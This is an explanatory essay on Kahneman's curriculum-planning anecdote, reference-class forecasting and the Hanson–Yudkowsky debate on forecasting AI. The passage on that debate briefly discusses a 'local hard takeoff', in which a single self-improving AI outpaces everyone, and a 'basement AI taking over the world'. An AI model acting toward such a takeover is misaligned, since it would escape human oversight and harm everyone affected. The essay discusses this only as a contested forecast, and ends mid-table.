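# Kahneman's planning anecdote and the outside view in debates about AI

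## The curriculum project and how the story has been told

Kahneman's planning anecdote is a true story about a bad forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told it in print and in talks for about thirty years. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. Its members expected to finish in about two years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that similar teams had needed seven to ten years and that many had given up. The team carried on, and the book took about eight years. The episode led Kahneman, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, to distinguish between two ways of forecasting. In September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, posted the story on the blog Overcoming Bias, where contributors also argued about how to forecast AI.

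An *inside view* is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, such as its plan, its people and its progress so far. An *outside view* is a forecast based on the outcomes of similar cases, which are called the *reference class*. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when past projects ran late.

### The meeting

Yudkowsky took the story from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on how people and organisations take risks. The paper dates the project to 1976. A small team of academics and teachers worked on it. Yudkowsky's version omits this detail, but Hayward (2013) includes it when quoting the same passage in *Major projects*, a blog entry prompted by the cost of an abandoned computer system in Britain's health service.

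The team had worked for about a year and made some progress when a meeting turned to how long the rest would take. Kahneman asked everyone to write on a slip of paper how many months it would take to finish a complete draft, ready to submit to the Ministry of Education. The answers, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months. This method was itself part of the planned syllabus, which would teach students that a group should collect private judgments before it starts talking.

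Kahneman then asked the curriculum expert to recall other teams that had developed a curriculum where none existed, and to say how much longer they had needed from a comparable stage. After a long silence, the expert answered that about 40% of them had eventually given up. He could think of none among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked whether the present team was better in any way, the expert said no and rated it slightly below average in resources and potential.

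Seven years is 84 months, nearly three times the longest estimate on the slips. If 40% of teams never finish, the gap is even larger, because half of all teams have a book only once five in six of the finishers are done, which is probably well past seven years.

Nobody in the room disputed the relevance of these figures or proposed stopping the project. The forecast was, in Kahneman and Lovallo's words, "quietly dropped from active debate", and the project was completed "some eight years later".

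### How the story reached Overcoming Bias

Overcoming Bias was a group blog about errors of judgment. Its two main contributors were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, when he drafted *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). He and Hanson had already disagreed on a mailing list in 2005 about whether past cases can guide forecasts of AI.

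Yudkowsky's post of 17 September 2007 consists almost entirely of the quotation, which follows a line naming the paper and a link to an earlier post. He added no argument of his own. A remark on the page about where to get the curriculum is a comment from a reader who was rereading the story many years later. Volunteers on LessWrong, the forum that later took over Yudkowsky's posts, went through his essays again in order, and their entry for this one, *[SEQ RERUN] Kahneman’s Planning Anecdote*, summarised it in one sentence.

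The argument was in the post he linked to, *Planning Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which had gone up about nine and a half hours earlier. The post described experiments on students who missed their own deadlines and recommended the outside view as a remedy. Yudkowsky advised planners to ask how long broadly similar projects had taken and to ignore whatever seemed special about their own. He wrote that the answer would sound "hideously long" and would be true. He also said that the method needed a reference class of broadly similar past projects, and that it would work for personal planning and some small organisational work but not for "messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport".

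Readers paid more attention to the argument than to the story. Three days later, *The Planning Fallacy and Software* (Warden, 2007) recommended the planning-fallacy post to programmers, who knew the problem well. *Inside/Outside View*, LessWrong's index page for the subject, lists that post with 234 points and 44 comments, and the post about the anecdote with 41 points and 8 comments.

The idea had appeared on the blog before either post. In July, Hanson (2007) quoted the same 1993 paper, though not the story, in *Beware the Inside View*. He had spent the Fourth of July on a 1,500-piece jigsaw and had several times felt sure that many pieces were missing or that extra ones had been mixed in. He overruled the feeling because so many wrong pieces seemed unlikely, and in the end one piece was missing and none was extra. Hanson proposed that most ways of overcoming bias similarly involve using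 an outside view to overrule an inside one. He closed by asking which outside views are valid and what would motivate people to apply them.

The definitions that Hanson copied out contain three points that the anecdote alone does not convey. Kahneman and Lovallo count "extrapolating current trends" as part of the inside view. In their outside view, the forecaster looks at the statistics for a class of cases, then compares the present case with the rest and judges where in the distribution it belongs, as the expert did with "slightly below average". They also concede that the method, though it does well with common events, is conservative and "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events", which matters more for applying it to AI than anything that happened in the meeting.

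In September 2011 David Brooks retold the story in a *New York Times* column, then discussed government efforts at economic recovery. In *Planning fallacy in the NYTimes*, a LessWrong thread about the column, one reader objected that the planning fallacy hardly applies to a recovery, because a recovery has no clearly defined finish and nobody knows whether the government's work speeds it up or slows it down.

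### Four tellings

Two months before Yudkowsky's post, Kahneman told the story to a class in California whose students included Jeff Bezos and Larry Page. The transcript appears in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (Kahneman, 2007). He told it at greater length in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), his best-selling book on judgment, and again to the podcaster Joseph Walker in *Dyads, And Other Mysteries* (2023). In each version, the estimates are between a year and a half and two and a half years and the failure rate is about 40%, but the dates and durations vary.

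| Telling | Date of the project | Time the finishing teams took | The team's own eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, Kahneman and Lovallo | 1976 | Seven to ten years from a comparable stage | Completion "some eight years later" |
| 2007, Kahneman | Probably the early 1970s | Seven to ten years | Eight years "to write" |
| 2011, *Thinking, Fast and Slow* | A few years after 1969 | Seven to ten years from a comparable stage | Completion eight years "later" |
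| 2023, Walker | About fifty years earlier | At least "seven, eight years", few over ten | No figure |

The 1993 and 2011 versions read as if eight years passed after the meeting. In the 2007 version, the book took eight years in all, which would leave about seven after the meeting, at the bottom of the expert's range. The 2011 version is also internally inconsistent. Kahneman asked how long the other teams had needed from that point on, and the answer was at least seven years. Yet he writes that nobody wanted to invest "six more years", as if the seven included the year already spent.

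In the 1993 text, the expert puts the failure rate at 40%, but a few lines later Kahneman and Lovallo describe the forecast as "an even chance of failure". They may have rounded, or they may have lowered the team's odds for being below average. The 40% figure is rough in either case. The expert gave it on the spot from memory, and according to the 2011 account he knew the history of "several" teams in some detail, so 40% could mean two teams out of five.

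Kahneman told the class in 2007, "I don't know whether I remember the story or the event", then added that he thought the expert had blushed. The expert shows discomfort in the 1993 version, seems to blush in the 2011 version, and blushes "in my story" in the 2023 version.

A surviving textbook lets us check part of the story. In October 1982 the US Army Research Institute issued Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein's *An Elementary Approach to Thinking Under Uncertainty*, an English adaptation of a Hebrew school text by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Shlomit Dekel. According to the Hebrew preface, the book originated in a lecture by Kahneman in a seminar run by Seymour Fox, head of the School of Education at the Hebrew University, and both men encouraged the curriculum. Kahneman named Fox in 2011 as the expert in the story. The School of Education developed the text with the ministry's Curriculum Center.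 This is very probably the book in the story, although the preface doesn't mention the meeting or any delay. The contents include a section on choosing "the relevant total group" and a chapter on how to use frequencies in problems that look exceptional, which is close to a lesson in the outside view.

If the Hebrew text that was complete before October 1982 is the book, the team would have finished less than seven years after a 1976 meeting, faster than every group the expert could remember. A start around 1974 and eight years in all would fit the 1982 text better, and would also fit Kahneman's 2007 account. The meeting itself is very unlikely to have been much later than 1976. Kahneman told Duke, in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, that he was unaware of the distinction between the inside and outside views until that day, and by June 1977 he and his collaborator Amos Tversky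 had written up a forecasting procedure in *Intuitive Prediction*.

The textbook also complicates the story's ending. Kahneman said in 2007 that some copies were printed and "never used", and in 2011 that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by the time the text arrived. He may be right about the ministry, but according to the textbook's preface, five junior high school teachers taught the material long before the book was ready, and Beyth-Marom and Dekel (1983) report a small-scale evaluation in *A curriculum to improve thinking under uncertainty*.

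### What follows from the story

Kahneman was most struck by Fox, the expert, who knew the history of the other teams and still wrote down about two years. "There was no contact between something he knew and something he said", Kahneman told the class in 2007. When someone suggested that Fox was perhaps being tactful, Kahneman answered that Fox "really didn't know". Fox wrote his estimate on a private slip and had no need to please anyone, which somewhat supports Kahneman's reading. The story is a single case, but it is enough to show that a person can know a base rate (how often an outcome occurred in the reference class) and fail to consult it until somebody asks.

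The team's reaction was a different failure. Everyone had heard the figures by then and they carried on anyway, so a better forecast would not have helped. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* Kahneman argues that because so many teams had failed, and the rest had taken so long, they should have inferred that writing a curriculum was much harder than it looked. But they judged from their own experience. They had an outline and a couple of chapters, and could not imagine what would fill seven years. He writes that the time went to divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies, none of which anyone could have put in a plan. He calls the decision to carry on "irrational perseverance" and says that he was slower to accept this lesson than the others.

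The outcome makes the story memorable, but it proves less than any other part. Fox's figures allowed for failure as well as for a finish in seven to ten years, so the team could have given up the next week without contradicting him. The result is strong evidence against the estimates on the slips of paper, whichever date one accepts for the meeting, but much weaker evidence about whether Fox's range was right. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the excerpt from the 2011 book that *McKinsey Quarterly* printed, Kahneman likewise calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" and says that it should not count as evidence for the outside view.

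Kahneman instead defended the method on general grounds, saying that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is properly chosen. The choice was easy for the curriculum because other teams had done the same kind of work. He told Walker in 2023 that it is harder for a film, because the class might be the director's earlier films or other films of the genre. He advised looking at several classes and thinking again if they disagree. He told Duke that the more novel a project is, the harder it is to find a good class. Shortly before Kahneman told Walker the story, Walker asked him whether AI would reduce human biases. Kahneman replied with a Hebrew saying that prophecy was given to fools, and said that forecasting the development of AI "makes very little sense".

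## How a reference-class forecast is made and how well it works

The procedure in Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report is a dialogue in which an analyst questions an expert. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the work.

The inside view uses what the report calls *singular* information, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel, and the outside view uses *distributional* information, such as the sales of other novels. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. In planning this makes them too optimistic, partly because many small risks add up to a large one. A building is ready on time only if every delivery arrives, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%. Planners who add a margin for slippage usually add too little, because they start from the original estimate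 and stay close to it.

### The five steps

The running example in the 1977 report is a publisher who wants to know how many copies a book will sell.

1. **Choose a reference class.** The class must resemble the present case in a meaningful way, and the expert must know its outcomes or be able to estimate them.
2. **Find the distribution of outcomes.** The expert gives the class average and some idea of the spread, for instance the share of such books that sell more than 15,000 copies.
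3. **Make an intuitive estimate.** Here the expert uses what is particular to the case. People tend to match the forecast to the impression: an editor who finds that only one manuscript in twenty impressed him more will predict sales in the top 5%.
4. **Assess predictability.** This is ρ, the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcomes. Without records, the analyst can ask how often the expert would correctly pick the better seller of two books. If that share is p, then τ = 2p − 1 is zero for coin-flipping and one for perfect ordering, and it serves as a crude substitute for ρ.
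5. **Move the estimate toward the class average.** The lower the predictability, the further it moves.

The last step uses this formula:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose the publisher expects to sell 12,000 copies, books of this type average 4,000, and the publisher would pick the better seller in 80% of pairs. Then τ is 0.6 and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. The corrected forecast would equal the class average if sales were completely unpredictable, and the publisher's original estimate if they were perfectly predictable.

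It is easy to apply the correlation in the wrong direction when adjusting a forecast. *The Outside View*, an online chapter on the method, reprints a film example that Lovallo and Kahneman published in 2003. The intuitive forecast is $95 million, the class average is $40 million and the correlation is 0.6. They arrive at $62 million, but the 1977 formula gives $73 million. Their calculation moves the forecast 60% of the way to the average when it should move it 40%. By the same method, a studio executive with perfect foresight, and so a correlation of 1, would have to discard his own forecast and use the average.

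The 1977 report also corrects the range around the estimate. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. A correlation (ρ) of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%, which many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found hard to believe. Intuitive ranges are much narrower than that. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time.

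Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1977 that the method tends to miss exceptional outcomes. They argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional, which is not worthwhile in most situations. They also wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

### The curriculum forecast worked through

The expert at Kahneman's meeting gave enough information for a rough forecast, if we assume that the present team shared the 40% failure rate and that finishing times were spread evenly between seven and ten years from the meeting. The second assumption is needed because the expert gave only the two ends of that range. The chance of having a book by year t is then 0.6 × (t − 7)/3 for t between seven and ten. The chance is zero at 30 months, the longest estimate on the slips, 20% at eight years, and 50% at nine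 and a half years.

The five-step formula needs an average, so it can cover only the teams that finish. Their average under the same assumption is 8.5 years. If the team's guess is two years and ρ is 0.2, which corresponds to ordering 60% of pairs correctly, the formula gives 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years.

That looks sensible, but only because ρ is low. With the publisher's 0.6, the answer would be 4.6 years, faster than any team the expert could remember. The formula depends on the assumption that guesses, as a group, centre on the class average. An editor's guesses roughly do, because he likes some manuscripts and dislikes others, but planners' guesses are too optimistic as a group. If every curriculum team expects to finish in two years, a guess of two years doesn't help identify which team will be quick, and the best forecast is 8.5 years. The formula therefore corrects a guess that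 is extreme compared with other guesses, but leaves much of any shared optimism in place.

One solution is to show the expert the distribution before asking for an intuitive estimate, as the 2003 version of the procedure does. The curriculum expert rated the team slightly below average. If that means nine years, the formula with ρ at 0.2 gives 8.6 years. Kahneman and Tversky suggested another solution, which is to predict the percentage by which a project will exceed its budget instead of predicting its cost. A class of past overruns measures the shared optimism directly, and most of the later practical work uses such a class.

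### Choosing the class

Kahneman and Tversky used the example of a book, which belongs to several classes at once, to show why choosing a reference class is awkward. Hard-cover novels supply plenty of data but vary widely. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new book could easily fall outside their range. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

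The curriculum expert's reference class was narrow and small. If his 40% failure rate meant two teams out of five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%, and the estimate of seven to ten years depends on the three teams that finished. That is still ample evidence against a two-year forecast, but a weak basis for a more precise one.

The most obvious class can also be the wrong one. In another example from 2003, a chemical company plans an olefin plant that uses a new processing technology. Other chemical plants that introduced new processes may be a better guide than existing olefin plants, which the manager thinks of first, because the new process could affect the outcome more than the product does.

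Kahneman gave a partial answer in 2023, when he advised Walker to try several classes and think again if they disagreed. He said this was what the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg would probably recommend, and that he himself was no longer the expert. The check is most useful when the classes share few members. A publisher who compares "novels" with "hard-cover novels" will find agreement, but mostly from counting the same books twice.

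Some questions seem to have no reference class. In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky called many prediction problems "essentially unique", such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. In such cases the expert has only singular information. But a few pages later they suggested recasting long-range questions. To forecast England's share of the world market in personalised urban transport systems in 2000, the expert could first estimate how England's shares would vary across many advanced technologies that year, then judge how transport systems would compare with the rest.

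This helps less than it first appears to. Nobody in 1977 knew England's market shares in 2000 either, so the expert would have to adjust the present shares for a long-term trend, which is itself a forecast. Kahneman and Tversky did not try to recast the leukemia question. A class of diseases that doctors could already cure would leave out those that still had no cure, much as a list of published textbooks would leave out the 40% of teams that gave up.

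### Experiments on students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) reported the first detailed experiments on the planning fallacy in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished before the records closed had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had given assuming everything went as badly as it could.

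But the predictions were quite informative. Students who expected to take longer did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77. They shared the same optimism as the group in the curriculum case, and here there are data to show it. With a reference-class average of 55.5 days and ρ at 0.77, the 1977 formula adjusts the average student's guess to about 39 days, which is still more than two weeks too early. Adding the average delay of 21.6 days to each guess would remove the bias and keep the ordering.

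Buehler and colleagues tested whether people predict better when they consult their own past. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. A control group just predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this, worked out what date it implied for the tutorial, and described how they might come to finish on that date.

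| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38.1% |
| Linked the past to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60.0% |

Recalling the past alone changed the forecasts little, which fits the case of the curriculum expert, who had the facts but did not use them. Linking the past to the present removed the optimism on average, because errors in the two directions now cancelled out, but it did not make individual forecasts more accurate.

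The students would have done even worse by relying entirely on their past records. They remembered finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline, but they completed the tutorial much earlier. A forecast from memory alone would have been about two and a half days too late on average, whereas the control group's predictions were 1.3 days too early. Strangers who predicted when the control students would finish were also too late, by 1.7 days. Yudkowsky's advice that the hideously long answer is the true one does not hold here. The researchers wrote that they had no compelling evidence that people can improve their accuracy by recalling past performance.

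*Planning Fallacy* describes other experiments by Buehler's group that give more support to the outside view. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which they said was when they usually finished. A forecast based on their past record would have been right. In a study of Christmas shopping, people who wrote out where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail made people's forecasts more optimistic but didn't make them finish earlier.

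More detail can sometimes improve a forecast. Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, had people list the parts of a task before estimating how long it would take, which made their estimates longer and less biased. *Backward planning* describes four experiments in which people who planned from the finish back to the start predicted later completion than people who planned forwards. Both techniques belong to the inside view. The results probably differ from those of the Christmas study because a list of parts, or a plan made in an unfamiliar order, can remind planners of steps they had forgotten, while a story of how the shopping will go leaves out the obstacles. These techniques are useful because people often have no obvious set of comparable projects.

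The closest test of the full method on personal projects is in Friesdorf's *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (2020), a dissertation that Buehler supervised. Friesdorf asked people how far their past projects had overrun their own predictions, rather than the deadlines. Reference-class forecasting made predictions less optimistic in three of four studies, which had 1,425 participants in total. In two earlier studies, Friesdorf had found that people who knew they tended to run slightly late were no less optimistic about their current project.

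### Roads, railways and dams

Governments keep much better records than students do. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), Flyvbjerg compared the forecast and actual costs of large transport projects. After adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast. Roads did better, with an average overrun of 20.4%, and bridges and tunnels fell in between at 33.8%. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He and his colleagues had reviewed several hundred forecasts, and none was a reference-class forecast. The pattern also holds in a larger set of 2,062 public projects from 104 countries, assembled by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester and described in Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021).

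Flyvbjerg shortened the procedure to three steps: find a class, establish its distribution, and compare the new project with it. The planner uses the distribution of past overruns to choose a percentage, called an *uplift*, to add to the estimate. A planner who accepts an even chance of exceeding the budget adds the median overrun, and a more cautious one adds more. Britain's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

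An uplift equal to the average past overrun removes the error that projects share, but not the variation between them. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects vary around the average overrun with a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points. If new projects behaved like the old ones, adding the average overrun to every rail estimate would cut the typical error (the root mean square) from about 59% of the estimate to 38%. For bridges and tunnels, which vary more, the error would fall only from about 71% to 62%.

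It is harder to establish whether reference-class forecasting has helped. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared Britain, which used the method, with the United States, which did not. Britain beat its target probability of finishing projects within budget by 12%, and the United States fell short by 17%. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and a larger budget is easier to stay within even if the forecast behind it is no better.

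Comparing forecasting methods on the same projects is a more direct test. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used real project data to compare reference-class forecasting with two standard techniques: Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the project plan many times with random variations, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the cost and progress so far. Reference-class forecasting predicted both cost and time best, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

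The broadest recent assessment is *Reference class forecasting*, a systematic review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues from November 2025. It examined 61 articles and found generally favourable results, with important exceptions. Using records of 420 public buildings in Turkey, Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that the method gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but statistical models that started from the detailed estimates did better once a detailed design existed. This is reasonable, since the inside view has few project details to use before design. Fridgeirsson studied 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no pressing reason to adopt the method, because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

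The review also covers a retrospective test of the method by Jenkins and colleagues on 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed. The more pessimistic forecasts would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, and the overall economic return would not have improved. The method applies the same uplift to every project in a class, so it doesn't help separate good projects from bad ones.

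Servranckx and colleagues studied 52 projects and found that matching on more features made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left to compare. Newer versions of the method try to reduce this trade-off by keeping a wide class and giving more weight to the most similar cases. Zani and Adey published one in 2025 that compares individual work packages when data on whole projects are missing. Cantarelli and colleagues advise caution about its results until others have tested it more widely.

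Researchers also disagree about what causes overruns. Flyvbjerg attributes them to optimism and to promoters who deliberately understate costs, and argues that honest errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved. Peter Love and colleagues put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the ordinary limits of forecasting, and point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Forecasters can use a reference class without settling this dispute, as long as the causes persist. But the cause matters if promoters adapt, because a promoter who knows that officials will add 45% can submit a lower figure.

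### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments ask about events with fewer precedents than a student's essay or a railway line, such as the fall of a government by a certain date, and score participants' probabilities against what happened. Kahneman told Walker that superforecasters, the best participants in the tournaments run by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, quite often look for more than one reference class.

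Good forecasters differ from others in many ways, so this observation doesn't show that the habit is what makes them good. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports a randomised comparison that comes closer to testing this. Some tournament participants received less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and over four years they were 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained participants. The training covered reference classes along with several other techniques, so the gain cannot be credited to reference classes alone.

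The tournaments also mostly concern the near future. Walker put the useful horizon at about six months. Kahneman said people can do fairly well over short and intermediate periods, but succeed so rarely with the distant future that "it's hardly worth talking about".

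## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether AI has a reference class

Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement began two years before Yudkowsky posted the anecdote, and it began over the same paper. On 11 October 2005, Hanson sent a summary of Kahneman and Lovallo's argument to extropy-chat, a mailing list about future technology (Hanson 2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). He asked whether people on the list overestimated technical change because they imagined how an innovation would come about instead of looking at how long similar innovations had taken.

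Yudkowsky answered that evening that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. He wrote that an outside view needs data that are close to independent draws from a single distribution, and that people who rely on looser analogies tend to choose them after deciding on the answer. He did not think the inside view could supply a date either, and said that anyone who put a number on AI's arrival was "just... plain... screwed".

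Hanson replied that the paper set no such condition. He argued that even an unprecedented event belongs to the class of events that someone once predicted would be unlike anything before. One could collect those predictions, count how many came true, measure how long they took, and use regression to adjust for their other features.

Yudkowsky thought this could not be done. He asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No list of such predictions existed, so anyone compiling one would tend to remember the successes or the failures, whichever suited their thesis. The outside view had worked for the curriculum because the reference class was obvious. He reserved the term "outside view" for cases where a statistical paper or an expert can report what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

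In his last message, Hanson quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when useful statistics exist. He wrote that inside views go wrong so often that people usually do much better with an outside view, even a rough one, just as simple linear models often beat expert intuition.

Hanson was right about the paper, and the curriculum story partly supports him, because Fox's figures were useful even though he probably knew fewer than a dozen teams. The evidence on linear models helps him less, because it comes mostly from questions such as medical diagnosis, where many similar cases have known outcomes. Hanson had not collected the class he proposed, so he could not show that it would beat an inside view of AI.

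### Hanson's growth forecast

Hanson already had a forecast with a more definite reference class. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over two million years. He described history as a few long periods, which he called modes, each with its own steady doubling time and separated by transitions to much faster growth. His preferred model has three economic modes, and he used the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

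| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if the speed-up repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | Unknown | None |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

The last column gives the forecast. Hanson assumed that the next transition would speed up growth about as much as an earlier one had, so he divided 6.3 years by each past speed-up. The result is a world economy that doubles roughly every one to two weeks. The 6.3 years is the model's estimate of the doubling time at the full industrial growth rate. World output was doubling only about every 15 years, but Hanson explains in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the model implies the shift from farming to industry is unfinished and growth is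 still approaching its full industrial rate.

In June 2008 Hanson gave a looser figure, "a week to a month", in *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) and in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum. He called each jump to faster growth a *singularity*. To estimate the date of the next one, he counted how many times the economy had doubled in each mode. It had doubled about nine times under hunting, seven under farming and already ten under industry, so by that count a transition was overdue. Animal brains had doubled 16 times, and if industry lasted as many doublings, the transition would come around 2075.

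Nothing in this class involves AI. Hanson arrived at AI by ruling out other sectors. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small part of a rich economy, so improving any one of them could not speed up growth overall. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries is paid as wages, so machines that replaced human labour would affect the whole economy. He thought the most likely way to get such machines within a century was to scan human brains and run copies of them on computers.

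*Outside View of Singularity* also argues that those who started each transition seem to have gained less of an advantage than those who started the previous one. Hanson attributed this partly to easier information sharing and greater interdependence. He therefore expected only moderate inequality next time, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". This was his main dispute with Yudkowsky, who expected a *local hard takeoff*, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and leaves everyone else behind. Both men expected an enormous change, and Hanson forecast an economy that doubles every two weeks.

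Hanson's method is a reference-class forecast because it uses completed transitions rather than extending the current growth rate. The class is very small, with only three past speed-ups. If the next speed-up comes from the same distribution, the chance that it falls between the smallest and largest of those three is one half. We can also test the rule on the past by applying the two earlier speed-ups to farming's doubling time of 909 years, which predicts an industrial doubling time of roughly four to six years. That is close to Hanson's fitted 6.3 years but well short of the 15 years that economists measured.

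The forecast also depends on the choice of model. Hanson's alternative model fits the data almost as well as his preferred one, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It splits the industrial era into two modes with much smaller speed-ups and puts the next doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to four years. Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900. The alternative predicted 35-fold growth in output over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry too late. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

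Hanson acknowledged that his evidence was weak. In the abstract of his growth paper he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". Others have fitted a single accelerating curve to the same history. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built such a model wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no more useful than verbal debate.

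Hanson ends the June 2008 post more firmly than this evidence allows. He wrote that people persist with the inside view because it shows off their knowledge, and that readers should expect "excuses" for why the next singularity is an exception. Yudkowsky later said this passage annoyed him into writing a reply.

### Yudkowsky's case for causal reasoning

Yudkowsky replied the next day with *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue based on Plato's argument for the immortality of the soul. Plato argues that because waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, life must likewise come from death, so the souls of the dead must exist in Hades. A sceptic called Phaecrinon objects that death and sleep are different. Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that his programmers are better than everyone else's.

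Phaecrinon answers that past delays on textbook projects are informative about the next project because all such projects are exposed to the same sorts of unforeseen delay. Death and sleep share only the description "cyclical processes", which does not mean that similar causes produce them. Someone else could just as well compare life to a candle, which burns down and does not relight.

He also points out that engineers take the inside view with great success. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had no earlier landings to count, and found a workable design by calculation. Plato reasonably replies that we trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have worked before. Phaecrinon says that in that case the outside view has a limited domain, and that the record of Greek philosophers gives him no confidence in analogies between processes with different causes.

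Phaecrinon's best argument is that two people with different causal models can argue about the mechanism and perhaps test it, while two people who each find a different reference class self-evident have no way to settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky gave the last word to Plato, who makes the strong reply that an argument that is easier to conduct isn't necessarily more accurate, and the two modellers may only be "coming to agreement on folly".

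Yudkowsky continued the argument in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, also from June 2008. Hanson replied that someone who understands the relevant abstractions can see a similarity of causal structure where another person sees only a surface similarity. He meant the abstractions of social science, which he thought Yudkowsky undervalued. He added that comparisons become harder as cases differ more, but he saw no sharp cutoff beyond which they become useless.

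That autumn Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI at length on Overcoming Bias, and they later collected the posts in a book. In one post, *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky described a kind of forecast he thought he could defend, a *weak inside view*, which reasons from causes to vague, qualitative predictions instead of dates and numbers. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced that trend. He argued that if better-designed minds did the same work a million times faster, progress ought to speed up, but he would not say by how much.

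Yudkowsky would trust such reasoning over a trend if it went down to a deeper level of causes and the balance of support was very lopsided. He admitted that he could not think of a historical case in which the two methods had conflicted, so this way of forecasting had no track record. One reader objected that computers already helped to design chips, and that each generation needed more of their help just to keep the trend going. People who had planned on progress faster or slower than Moore's law had usually failed. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to resolve that disagreement.

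Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the sequence of growth modes did not continue, and Hanson gave that outcome a probability of between a quarter and a half. This modest claim is much easier to defend than the warning about excuses.

### Reference class tennis

In November 2009 a LessWrong blogger who signed as taw began to apply reference classes to contested beliefs. He conceded in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* that choosing the proper class is "not straightforward". But in a later post he classed belief in the singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%.

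Yudkowsky responded in February 2010 with *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010). He coined the phrase *reference class tennis* for a dispute in which each side cites a different class and neither can show that its own is right. He added a class of his own to show how easily anyone can come up with one.

| Who | Reference class | Past cases | Prediction for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
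| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Failed prophecies | No new world arrives |
| Hanson | Transitions to faster growth | Brains, hunting, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up, and no single project takes over |
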